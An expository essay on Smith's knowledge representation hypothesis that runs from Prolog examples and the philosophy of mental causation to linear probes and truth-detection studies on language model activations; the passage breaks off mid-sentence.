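# The Knowledge Representation Hypothesis: Do an AI System's Stored Propositions Cause Its Behaviour?

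## What the knowledge representation hypothesis says

According to the knowledge representation hypothesis, any intelligent machine contains parts that people can read as statements of what the machine knows, and these parts help to cause the behaviour that shows this knowledge. The name and the usual wording come from Brian Cantwell Smith's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). Smith thought that most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) already took the hypothesis for granted but had not stated it rigorously enough for anyone to judge it. He did not present it as a discovery or as something he believed.

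Smith's thesis is about the design of 3-LISP, a programming language in which a program could reason about its own workings. Several researchers had suggested that a program could do this if its builders gave it representations of itself, much as they already gave programs representations of electronic circuits or blood infections. Smith wanted to identify the assumptions behind this practice before extending it, and he formulated the hypothesis to state them.

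### Smith's two wordings

Smith first argues informally that any process that can reason intelligently about the world must contain structures, "of a roughly linguistic sort", that represent whatever it knows and believes. He uses himself as an example. He knows that the sun sets each evening, so on this view his mind contains a symbolic structure, in some internal code, that represents this fact. Another part of his mind works on such structures. It combines the one about sunsets with another representing that it is now tea time, and produces the thought that the sun will soon set.

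The process that combines the structures responds only to their form, such as their shape or spelling, and has no access to what they mean. This is what "formal" means in the hypothesis. Smith's example is the interpreter for the programming language LISP, the component that carries out a program's instructions. The interpreter returns 5 for the expression (+ 2 3), but only the people using it take the numeral 2 to stand for the number two.

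Smith's shorter summary, the one that later textbooks quote, has two clauses. Every "mechanically embodied intelligent process" will have parts that satisfy both:

- Clause (a): outside observers naturally take these parts "to represent a propositional account of the knowledge" that the whole process exhibits.
- Clause (b): whether or not anyone reads them that way, the same parts "play a formal but causal and essential role" in producing the behaviour that shows the knowledge.

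Rapaport (2004), in *The Knowledge-Representation Hypothesis*, presents the two wordings side by side, and they differ slightly. The informal one requires structures that resemble language, while the summary requires only that observers can read the parts as a propositional account. Parts that look nothing like sentences, such as patterns of numbers, could therefore satisfy the summary. The difference hardly mattered in 1982, when the programs Smith had in mind contained sentence-like formulas, but it matters a good deal for neural networks.

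Smith gives the example of a process that people are inclined to say knew dinosaurs were warm-blooded. If the hypothesis is right, the best explanation of how the process works will identify an ingredient that represents this proposition, and that ingredient will have caused the behaviour that led people to credit the process with the knowledge. Such behaviour includes the process's answers about where dinosaurs probably lived, its assumptions about other aspects of their existence, and its response to proposals about why they died out. Smith looks for the proposition's effects in tasks that concern something else, and he does not list reciting the sentence "dinosaurs were warm-blooded".

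Neither clause requires the whole system to be able to inspect or report these parts. The component that works on them has access only to their form. Smith saw no more reason to expect the whole system to have access to them than to expect a camera to photograph its own shutter.

Smith also distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. On the strong version, knowing requires representation, so a system without representational parts could not know anything. On the weak version, it is merely possible to build a system that knows things by means of representation. The two-clause summary is closer to the strong version because it covers any intelligent process. Smith saw no reason to accept the strong version and was also sceptical of the weak one. He pointed out that assessing either would require a definition of "represent" and a decision about what would convince us that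 an artificial process behaves intelligently. He still worked under the hypothesis because he thought it deserved attention.

Later researchers were more sympathetic to the hypothesis. In their textbook *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2004), Ronald Brachman and Hector Levesque quote Smith's summary and draw from it the policy of building systems whose behaviour depends, by design, on symbols that stand for propositions. An engineer could follow that policy while doubting that every intelligent machine must work this way. In *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (2023), a manifesto by specialists in the field, Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues read the hypothesis as claiming that any generally intelligent agent must work this way. They hold that any general theory of intelligence will need declarative representations, but they report that some researchers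 disagree, notably connectionists, who work with neural networks, and they call the question open.

### Declarative and procedural knowledge

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and its French translation are two sentences that express one proposition. People can hold different attitudes toward the same proposition. John may know, hope or fear that Mary will come to the party. If he knows or believes it, he treats it as true, and Brachman and Levesque see no need to distinguish knowing from believing any further. AI researchers generally use "knowledge" in this loose sense, for any proposition that a system treats as true, even if it is false.

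People also know how to do things, and it is much less clear that this knowledge involves propositions. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle named this contrast in the title of his presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946). The corresponding terms in AI are procedural and declarative. Declarative knowledge is knowledge that something is so, held in a form that different tasks can draw on. Procedural knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, built into the process that does it. Brachman and Levesque give the example of someone who reads, in a book on South America, that about half the population of Peru lives in the Andes. The reader cannot tell which later tasks will need this fact, so she cannot build it into each of them in advance and has to keep it in a form she can use to answer a quiz or plan a journey. A cyclist who shifts her weight in a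 bend does not seem to consult any such fact.

Early AI research moved back and forth between the two. McCarthy (1959), in *Programs with Common Sense*, described the advice taker, a program that its users would improve by telling it things. He observed that people instruct machines mostly in commands, but instruct one another mostly in statements about the situation, with a few commands to say what they want. He granted that a machine executes commands faster and that commands don't require it to have any earlier knowledge. But statements can build on the knowledge a program already has. They also have logical consequences that nobody needs to spell out, and their order matters less, so an instructor needs to know little about the program's current state.

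In his worked example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. McCarthy writes the situation as formulas, such as at(I,desk), at(desk,home) and at(car,home). He adds formulas for the facts that one can walk within the home and drive within the county, for what going somewhere achieves, and for the goal, want(at(I,airport)). The program was to deduce from sixteen such premises that walking to the car and then driving would bring the person to the airport. The last formula in the deduction is do(go(desk,car,walking)), and deducing it triggers the action. So the formulas that a reader understands as facts about desks and cars also cause the program to act. Smith's two clauses, written more than twenty years later, describe this design rather well.

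McCarthy had not begun to write the program when he presented its design, and he left open how it would select sixteen relevant premises from everything in its memory. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to the premises in the discussion that followed the paper. McCarthy had assumed that if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. But if "at" can mean "near", as "at the desk" suggests, a chain of such steps would put everything near everything else.

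Selecting the relevant facts was the harder problem. Smith recounts that early general reasoners, including Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's General Problem Solver and various programs that proved theorems in logic, were hard to make effective in particular cases because so much problem-solving expertise is specific to a domain. Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the problem in the logic-based systems of the day. Their advantage was that each fact was valid on its own, whatever else the system contained. But their proof procedures would try any fact that the rules of logic allowed, whether or not it was likely to help. Winograd estimated that doubling the number of facts squared the running time. The existing systems usually held fewer than a hundred facts, and often fewer than ten.

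In the early 1970s some researchers, especially at MIT, turned instead to procedures for specific problems in simple worlds. Smith counts Winograd's own earlier work among these. An ordinary program spends no time deciding what to do next, because the programmer has already decided when each piece of knowledge will be used. According to Winograd, the drawback is that the program can do only what its author planned, and a change to one subroutine can disrupt others that rely on it. Programming languages such as Planner were intended as a middle course. A Planner rule for putting block X on block Y is a recipe (clear the top of Y, grasp X, move it over, let go), but the system finds the rule by matching it against the current goal, so the programmer doesn't have to call it by name.

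According to Smith, the representational approach grew out of dissatisfaction with both camps. Researchers went back to general descriptions of the objects and categories in a program's world to regain flexibility. They tried to keep the effectiveness of procedures in the component that determines what to do with those descriptions. Most expert systems of the time, programs that applied specialist knowledge in a narrow field, followed this pattern with some success. This history supports the view that representations are useful to engineers, but it is much weaker support for the strong version, that nothing could know anything without them.

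### Two programs that print colours

Brachman and Levesque use two short programs in the language Prolog to show what the hypothesis requires. A Prolog programmer writes facts and rules, and Prolog applies them through what the Simon Fraser University tutorial *Introduction to Prolog* calls a built-in backtracking search. When one line fails, the search goes back to the last choice and tries the next line. The symbol `:-` means "if" (or, for a command, "to do this, do the following"), commas join the steps, and capital letters are placeholders for any item. The exclamation mark commits the search to the current line, so it tries no later alternatives.

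One of the programs, which it is convenient to call the print-rule program, has four lines.

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `printColor(snow) :- !, write("It's white.").` | For snow, print "It's white." |
| `printColor(grass) :- !, write("It's green.").` | For grass, print "It's green." |
| `printColor(sky) :- !, write("It's yellow.").` | For the sky, print "It's yellow." |
| `printColor(X) :- write("Beats me.").` | For anything else, print "Beats me." |

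The other, the stored-fact program, keeps the printing apart from the facts about colour.

| Line | Effect or meaning |
|---|---|
| `printColor(X) :- color(X,Y), !, write("It's "), write(Y), write(".").` | To print the colour of X, find a Y that is the colour of X, then print Y |
| `printColor(X) :- write("Beats me.").` | If the search finds no such Y, print "Beats me." |
| `color(snow,white).` | Snow is white |
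| `color(sky,yellow).` | The sky is yellow |
| `color(X,Y) :- madeof(X,Z), color(Z,Y).` | X has colour Y if X consists of Z and Z has colour Y |
| `madeof(grass,vegetation).` | Grass consists of vegetation |
| `color(vegetation,green).` | Vegetation is green |

No line here states that grass is green. The program gets there as follows.

1. The request is printColor(grass). It matches the top line, with X standing for grass, so the search needs a Y for which color(grass,Y) holds.
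2. The facts about snow and the sky do not match. The rule about what things consist of does, so the search now needs a Z for which madeof(grass,Z) holds, and then the colour of that Z.
3. The line madeof(grass,vegetation) makes Z vegetation.
4. The search looks for color(vegetation,Y). Snow and sky fail again, and the rule about what things consist of leads nowhere, because no line gives a constituent of vegetation. The last line matches and makes Y green.
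5. The program prints "It's green."

Brachman and Levesque want to count "grass is green" among the things this system knows, although the system holds it only implicitly. A propositional account of what a system knows, in the sense of clause (a), can therefore consist of a few propositions and some means of deriving the rest.

One could describe either program as knowing that snow is white (and as believing, wrongly, that the sky is yellow). Yet Brachman and Levesque call only the stored-fact program knowledge-based. Its line color(snow,white) reads naturally as the proposition that snow is white, and the program prints "white" because its search finds this line. Deleting the line removes the answer. The nearest counterpart in the print-rule program is the line that prints "It's white.", which represents at most a belief about what to print.

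The deletion test alone does not separate the two programs, because both lines have a causal role. Without its snow line, the print-rule program also stops printing "It's white." No part of that program reads as a fact about snow, though, because the snow line serves only one task. The line color(snow,white) would also serve a new routine that lists every white thing, or one that paints a picture. A new line recording that canaries are yellow, or a correction to the colour of the sky, would likewise be available to every routine that uses colours.

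Brachman and Levesque say the two programs behave identically. This is true for snow, grass and sky, but for vegetation the stored-fact program prints "It's green." and the print-rule program prints "Beats me." The stored-fact program can answer because a fact its programmers needed for grass also gives the colour of vegetation.

Looking up stored facts and reasoning with them makes a system slower. Advocates of procedural knowledge would rather "compile out" the facts by distributing them among the routines that need them, as in the print-rule program. Brachman and Levesque concede that this may be the better choice for a fixed set of tasks. They suspect that stored facts are more useful when the tasks can't be known in advance, but admit they have no definitive argument for this.

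### What a language model is

The same textbook calls neural networks perhaps the most serious challenge to the hypothesis, and language models are neural networks. A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To produce an answer, software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

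The model turns the tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The numbers produced for a particular prompt are called activations. Each layer's computation depends on its weights. Large models have many billions of weights, which stay fixed while the model runs.

Training sets the weights. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Finetuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material, for example to make the model answer questions instead of just continuing the text.

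Nobody writes facts into a language model's weights. Engineers choose the network's design and training material, and the training procedure favours good predictions without specifying how the network should store whatever it needs to make them. The training text contains many sentences about snow, but the trained network consists of unlabelled numbers. When a model completes "The colour of snow is" with "white", people readily say that it knows snow is white, as they might of either Prolog program. Researchers can read the Prolog code to see whether a stored proposition lies behind the answer, but they need experiments to find out whether any part of a language model represents that snow is white, and whether that part produces the answer.

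## The separate claims in the hypothesis and how each can be tested

Smith's two clauses contain six claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others. Clause (a) implies that an intelligent process has identifiable parts, and states that observers naturally read these parts as propositions. Clause (b) states that the parts affect behaviour, that they do so by their form and not their meaning, and that they are essential to that behaviour. The word "any" at the start of the summary extends these claims to every intelligent process.

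The lecture slides that accompany *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* reduce the hypothesis to two issues, one for each clause. This division is enough for engineers, who know which parts they put into a program and why. Someone who studies a finished system without knowing how it works has to consider each claim separately, because some are much easier to test than others.

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | What people must agree on first |
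|---|---|---|---|
| Parts: the system has identifiable parts | A division into parts that holds up from one task to the next | The failure of every plausible division | What counts as a part |
| Reading: observers naturally read the parts as propositions | Independent observers with the same key reach the same propositions, even for parts new to them | Observers disagree, or need a new key for each part | The key, and what "naturally" means |
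| Causal: the parts affect behaviour | Changing a part, and nothing else, changes the behaviour | No change to the part makes a difference, even with any backups disabled | Which behaviour shows the knowledge |
| Formal: they do so by form, not meaning | Behaviour stays the same when the meaning differs and the form does not | States with the same form but different meanings have different effects | What belongs to a part's form |
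| Essential: the behaviour requires the parts | For one system, the behaviour stops without them; for all systems, an argument that nothing else could produce it | The behaviour continues without them, in this system or in another | Whether the claim is about one system or all |
| Universal: this holds of every intelligent process | An argument from what intelligence requires; cases are not enough | One intelligent process without such parts | A test of intelligence |

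### Finding parts and reading them

A system can behave as if it knew something without having a part that represents it. Brachman and Levesque give the example of a chess program. Its opponent might explain a move by saying that the program believed its queen was vulnerable but still wanted to attack the rook, while a programmer might say that a search to depth 4 returned a value of +7. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the opponent's way of describing a system the intentional stance. It is more useful for choosing a reply, but it doesn't show what the program contains. The program may well store the position of the pieces, while its apparent goal of getting a knight out early emerges from its evaluation procedures and library of openings, with no single part representing that goal.

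*Learning at the Knowledge Level* quotes Allen Newell's definition of knowledge as whatever one can ascribe to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the assumption that it is rational. Someone using this definition can be right about what a system knows without knowing anything about its parts. Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, makes a similar point about linguistics. Noam Chomsky and Richard Montague described the knowledge that speakers use, but it does not follow that speakers store the rules as statements and reason from them.

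Testing the claim that a system has parts that represent propositions requires evidence from inside the system. In a Prolog program, the lines of code are obvious candidates for these parts. In a neural network, the candidates include single numbers, groups of numbers and patterns across a whole layer. A researcher who finds nothing among one kind can always try another, so the claim is easier to confirm than to refute.

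The reading claim also depends on the observer. The line color(snow,white) is easy to read because a programmer chose English words for it. Suppose someone replaces "color" with r1, "snow" with k1 and "white" with k2 throughout the stored-fact program, and adds a table that translates requests and answers. The program still prints "It's white." for snow, but a stranger would not naturally take r1(k1,k2) to mean that snow is white unless they had the translation table.

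If any key is allowed, the claim is too easy to satisfy. One could pair the lines of a payroll program with an arbitrary list of facts about dinosaurs and call the list a reading of the program. A key counts as evidence only if it also works for parts of the system that nobody consulted when drawing it up. Even then, observers may disagree about whether a complicated key is natural, and Smith gives no standard for deciding.

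### Causal and essential parts

An experimenter can test the causal claim by intervention, which means deliberately changing part of the system and observing how its behaviour changes. Brachman and Levesque rely on this test when they say that the stored-fact program prints "It's green." for grass because of its two lines about vegetation. They consider "because" justified, since removing either line would change the answer. People can agree on the result even if they disagree about how to interpret the lines.

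A test that changes the program's behaviour is more informative than one that doesn't. Suppose a programmer adds the line color(grass,green) at the end of the stored-fact program. When someone asks about grass, the search still reaches vegetation first and takes the answer from there. If the programmer then deletes color(vegetation,green), the search fails on that route, goes back and finds the new line, so the program still prints "It's green." The deleted line had produced the original answer, but the deletion doesn't reveal this. Changing the line to color(vegetation,brown) would have revealed it, because the program would then have printed "It's brown."

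In this example, the vegetation line is a cause of the answer but isn't essential to it, even in this one program. "Essential" can also mean that no system could behave this way without a part of this kind. The print-rule program refutes that stronger claim for one small behaviour, since it prints the colour of snow although none of its lines reads as a fact about snow. Deleting parts from a single system can't establish the stronger claim, which would need an argument about what the behaviour requires.

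Some of these arguments are about the resources a system needs. Kirsh reports that the AI researcher Nils Nilsson thought the demands of storage and indexing limit how much knowledge designers can compile into procedures, and that real flexibility requires declarative statements. Stanley Rosenschein and his colleagues were more optimistic about compiling. In their approach, the designer does the reasoning in advance and builds the resulting reactions into the machine. Kirsh regards how far this can work as an empirical question. Whatever the answer, an argument from limited resources would show only that stored propositions are essential in practice.

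Whether stored propositions are essential may also depend on when the system is tested. According to *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus observed that in skills such as chess, novices reason about what to do, whereas experts recognise the situation and react. If he is right, a player might need stored propositions to acquire a skill but no longer use them once she has it. Testing only the expert would then reveal no essential role for them.

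### Whether every intelligent process works this way

No number of examples can prove the universal claim, because the next intelligent system might work differently. A single counterexample would refute it, but people would have to agree both that the system was intelligent and that it had no such parts. Smith called the question of what would convince us that an artificial process behaves intelligently "virtually intractable". Establishing that the system had no such parts is also difficult, because it again requires showing that every way of dividing the system into parts has failed.

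The roboticist Rodney Brooks challenged the claim. As Kirsh describes his position, carefully tuned control systems with simple connections between them can produce most intelligent behaviour without concepts or stored statements. Kirsh gives the example of a robot hand that yields to whatever it touches. The hand can grasp an object by moving to its rough centre and closing on contact. It doesn't have to compute the object's three-dimensional shape and the final position of every joint, which engineers once assumed was necessary.

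The hand counts against the universal claim only if grasping takes intelligence. Kirsh's version of the mainstream assumption covers only intelligence "that transcends insect-level intelligence", which would probably exclude the hand. The restriction is reasonable, but a defender could raise the threshold each time a robot reached it. If a system eventually had to use stored propositions to count as intelligent, the claim would be true by definition and no observation could test it.

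### Form, meaning and the soprano

The formal claim is close to true by definition for digital computers, and Smith calls it "the basic claim of computation". Suppose a decorator uses an exact copy of the stored-fact program in which "snow" is the name of a paint. The line color(snow,white) now describes the paint, but both copies print the same answer. To refute the formal claim, someone would have to find two such copies that behaved differently with the same input, and the way computers work doesn't allow that.

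The hypothesis is substantive when applied to people. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn examined it in *Computation and cognition* (1980), which suggests that there is a natural domain of human functioning that scientists can address entirely in terms of formal symbols or algorithms.

The phrase "formal but causal" can sound contradictory, but an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske helps to explain it. A soprano sings a plea on a high note and a glass shatters. Her words mean something, but the glass breaks because of their pitch and loudness. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* notes that the effect would be the same if the sounds had no meaning. According to the hypothesis, a stored sentence also has its effects because of its form. This invites the objection that its content, what it says about the world, explains nothing about the behaviour.

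Many philosophers think that content doesn't depend only on form, and if they are right, the objection is more serious. Externalists hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings and history. A person thinks about water because her world contains water. Her physical twin, on a planet with a liquid that seems like water but has a different chemistry, would think about that liquid instead. Yet everyday explanations rely on content. PhilPapers' *Externalism and Mental Causation* gives the example of someone who puts a bucket over a fire partly because she believes that the water in it is frozen. The belief has this effect because of its content, and a belief that the water was steaming hot would not have had it.

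The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* uses a vending machine example that goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor to illustrate the difficulty. A coin is a quarter because a United States mint produced it, but the machine responds only to intrinsic features such as size and weight, so it will also accept a good counterfeit. If brains respond only to the intrinsic features of their own states, the content of those states seems to make no more difference to behaviour than a coin's history makes to the machine.

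A related worry, the exclusion problem, arises even without externalism. Many different physical states could realise the same belief. In each case the physical state seems sufficient to produce the behaviour, so the belief seems to have no effect of its own. The same reasoning would imply that biological and geological properties have no effects either. Some philosophers conclude that the reasoning must be faulty, while others want an explanation of how any of these properties can have effects.

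One reply to the externalist version is that thoughts also have narrow content, which physical duplicates share whatever their surroundings. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker, so it could help produce behaviour. Critics doubt that narrow content exists. A quarter and a perfect slug have the same size and weight, but it would be strange to conclude that they share a "narrow value".

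In reply, Dretske grants that a state triggers a movement only through its intrinsic features, but he asks how the state came to have that effect. When a pupil raises her hand to get the teacher's attention, an internal state makes her arm go up. On Dretske's account, she learned to respond this way because the state reliably correlated with the fact that raising a hand gets the teacher's attention, and so indicated that fact. What the state indicates is therefore a "structuring cause", which explains why the state produces this movement and not another. Critics object that the brain also responds only to local features during learning. They add that, on Dretske's account, content explains what happened when the pupil learned, but we want to know why she is raising her hand now.

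Other philosophers say that the content and the physical state explain different things. When someone reaches for a glass she believes contains water, the physical state explains why her arm moves, and the content explains why the movement is an attempt to get water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that this connection between content and action may come only from how people describe actions. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit hold that only physical properties produce behaviour, but that content is still relevant to explaining it because those properties realise the content. Another reply appeals to the success of psychology. If the best causal explanations of behaviour refer to beliefs, then beliefs are causes, and a theory of causation that denies this needs revising. This argument may show that content makes a difference, but it doesn't explain how.

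None of these replies has ended the debate, but the hypothesis does not require settling it. Under clause (b), the structures themselves cause the behaviour, whatever meaning observers attach to them. If their content had no causal role, the structures would still cause the behaviour, though it would be less clear why it is useful to call them knowledge. Dretske's account fits trained networks fairly well, because what is written about snow in the training text helps explain why the network has the weights it has. His critics can reply that the finished network computes with those weights regardless of where they came from.

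Experimenters can at least check whether the effects of a part of the system fit its supposed meaning. If a stored line represents the proposition that snow is white, changing "white" to "green" should make the system behave as though snow were green. By contrast, a soprano whose singing shatters a glass could sing a request with the opposite meaning on the same note and still shatter it.

### Editing the two programs

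A change in a single answer is weak evidence of this fit, as an experiment on the two Prolog programs shows. Suppose a programmer extends both programs to cover hedges and moss. The print-rule program gets two more lines that print "It's green.", and the stored-fact program gets madeof(hedge,vegetation) and madeof(moss,vegetation). Both now give the same answers for snow, grass, hedges and moss. The programmer then makes one change at a time, undoing each before making the next.

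| Change | Grass | Hedge | Moss | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print-rule program: the grass line now prints "It's white." | White | Green | Green | White |
| Stored-fact program: madeof(grass,vegetation) becomes madeof(grass,snow) | White | Green | Green | White |
| Stored-fact program: color(vegetation,green) becomes color(vegetation,brown) | Brown | Brown | Brown | White |

Editing the grass line has the same result in both programs, so it distinguishes them no better than deleting the snow line did. Editing the vegetation line does distinguish them, because it changes the answer for everything that consists of vegetation, including hedges and moss, which the line doesn't mention. No single-line edit to the print-rule program would do this.

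A print-rule program could produce the same result if its lines for grass, hedges and moss all called one shared routine that prints "It's green." Editing that routine would change all three answers, yet the routine represents at most what to print. A programmer can tell the two programs apart by adding a routine that paints pictures. If this routine looks up its colours in the stored facts, the edited stored-fact program will paint a brown hedge. Editing the shared printing routine has no effect on the choice of paint.

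A broad effect is not enough evidence either. Deleting the top line of the stored-fact program, which finds a colour and prints it, makes the program print "Beats me." for everything, including snow. A changed belief about vegetation would not be expected to affect the answer about snow. A change to a part supports an interpretation of that part only if it affects other tasks as one would expect from the altered proposition and leaves unrelated answers alone.

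Generality is the extent to which a change in one stored proposition changes behaviour in tasks that never mention it. Testing for generality is more informative than testing for a simple causal effect because it also bears on the reading claim. Kirsh explains that a few contexts are not enough to establish what someone means, because a person who drew inferences about desks in only a few situations might mean "wooden object" by "desk". Kirsh also points out that people can use what they learn in astronomy to make a calendar, which makes sense if both subjects draw on propositions composed of similar elements.

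Generality is a matter of degree, partly because reasoning has limits. In their textbook, Brachman and Levesque describe a system that stores two facts: a patient is allergic to one drug, and anyone allergic to that drug is also allergic to a second. The system needs both facts to rule out prescribing the second drug to this patient, so removing the fact about the patient's allergy should affect decisions about the second drug, even though that drug isn't named in it. They also warn that any reasoning procedure that always answers in reasonable time will sometimes miss a consequence or draw a wrong one. A system may therefore store a proposition and still fail to apply it everywhere it is relevant. It may also store several copies of the proposition, in which case editing one would leave behaviour on some tasks unchanged.

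### Cognitive penetrability

Pylyshyn had a related criterion for human behaviour. He called an action cognitively penetrable if it depends on what the person believes. In Brachman and Levesque's example, people who hear a fire alarm normally leave the building, but they stay if they believe it is a test. They stay whether they read about the test in a notice or heard about it from a colleague, which suggests that their response depends on the proposition and not on the words or sights that conveyed it.

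A blink, by contrast, is not penetrable. People blink when an object approaches their eye even if they firmly believe that it won't touch them. The textbook also includes a question about the sense in which a reaction to a loud noise is penetrable. A plausible answer is that the initial startle is not penetrable, but what the person does next is. Penetrability is therefore a property of particular responses, and the same person can have both penetrable and impenetrable ones.

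Perceptual illusions also persist whatever a person believes. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Diachronic Penetrability*, report that Fodor used such illusions to distinguish observing from forming beliefs about what one perceives. In his view, perceptual systems produce their outputs largely without using a person's other knowledge, and she then weighs those outputs against everything relevant that she knows. Someone who has measured two lines may believe that they are equal, and say so, while one of them still looks longer. Her belief affects her answer but not how the lines look. A failure on one task in a test of generality therefore doesn't show that the system lacks the proposition, and experimenters need some independent reason to expect the task to draw on it.

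Penetrability does not show that any one part of a system represents the belief. Suppose the programmer who maintains the print-rule program learns that a drought has turned all vegetation brown, and rewrites the lines for grass, hedges and moss. The answers change together, just as they do after the single edit to the stored-fact program, although no line of the print-rule program represents a fact about vegetation. If a system's behaviour changes when it is told something, that shows the behaviour depends on information of that kind. To find out whether one stored proposition causes the change, an experimenter has to alter that proposition directly and see how far the effects reach.

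## When an internal state counts as representing a proposition

To test clause (a) on a language model, an observer needs a way to read propositions from the model's activations. Researchers usually look for one by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a piece of information from the activations.

The key has to yield a proposition, not just a topic. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, a system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the complete proposition isn't enough either, because the system could hold it as a belief, a goal or a mere supposition. Chalmers also distinguishes judgments that are active at a given moment, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing beliefs, which it would encode in its weights.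 The belief that Paris is the capital of France is a standing belief, since people hold it even while they are asleep. Smith's hypothesis is largely about standing beliefs, but probes usually read activations, so they reveal a stored belief only when a prompt activates it.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. She collects statements whose truth she already knows, runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer after the last token. She labels each record 1 for true or 0 for false. The probe receives only the recorded numbers, not the statement. A linear probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

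p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the h's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights, and b is a constant. The function σ turns any sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the w's and b to minimise the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is the label. The language model's own weights do not change. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on examples she did not use for training, as in *Conditional probing* (2021).

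Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let h₁ be 1 if the place names in a statement often occur together and 0 if they don't, and let h₂ be 1 if the statement contains "not" and 0 if it doesn't. The researcher trains the probe only on statements without "not" and gets w₁ = 4, w₂ = 0 and b = −2.

| Statement | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | p | Is the probe right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
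| Paris is in France | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Paris is not in France | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | No |

The first statement adds −ln 0.88, or 0.13, to the total that training is meant to reduce. With the label 0, it would have added 2.13. The probe is always right on statements like the first two, so the activations carry information that predicts whether such statements are true. But neither number marks a statement as true. The probe relies on which names go together, and this matches the truth only in statements without the word "not".

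### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

No choice of w₁, w₂ and b classifies all four statements correctly. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, could do so by learning that a statement is true when exactly one of the two numbers is 1. But the probe would then be computing each statement's truth from two numbers that the language model itself might never combine.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and train a probe to predict these labels. The labels reflect nothing about language, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random labels. Suppose a flexible probe identifies parts of speech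 with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a linear probe scores 95% and 70%. The linear probe is less accurate, but its selectivity is 25 points rather than 5, so its result is better evidence about the network. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists selectivity among the tools for evaluating probes.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. According to *DirectProbe* (2021), the outcome depends on the type of classifier, its training procedure and its initial weights. A researcher who finds nothing may have chosen the wrong probe. *DirectProbe* suggests studying the geometry of the activations directly, for instance by measuring the distance between regions with different labels. This removes the dependence on a particular classifier, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the information.

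Networks can encode information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues found that models encoded linguistic properties irrelevant to their training task. In artificial tasks, probes could read such properties well above chance even when the properties varied at random. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed properties from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much its predictions worsened. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property.

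For this reason, Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call decoding by itself "merely correlational". They cite an experiment in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. So models use some of the information that probes find, but showing this requires an intervention.

### Attempts to read truth off activations

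Real probes have failed in the same way as the invented one above. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recount that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes in 2023 on labelled true and false statements and achieved high accuracy. In an earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that these statements contained no negations. When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. Training the probes on other negated sentences did not solve the problem.

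Probes of this kind also need labels, so researchers can train them only on statements whose truth people already know. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method gives the probe pairs consisting of a statement and its denial, and trains it to assign them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

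(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 0.01, two answers of 0.5 give 0.25, and the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.13. The total stays the same if the probe swaps every pair of answers, so researchers still have to find out whether a high probability means "true" or "false".

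Herrmann and Levinstein report that these probes were also unreliable when sentences were rephrased with negations. They blame the method's central assumption, because many properties besides truth are consistent in the required way, such as being true and easy to verify, or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that tracked one of these would score just as well as one that tracked truth.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded in 2023 by looking for representations that remain coherent under negation and other logical operations. Their results were mixed. In some cases, the direction in activation space that separated true from false statements about cities differed for negated statements. One of their hypotheses was that models represent the truth of various types of statement without having a single truth feature. They also tested whether altering activations along such directions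 changed a model's verdicts.

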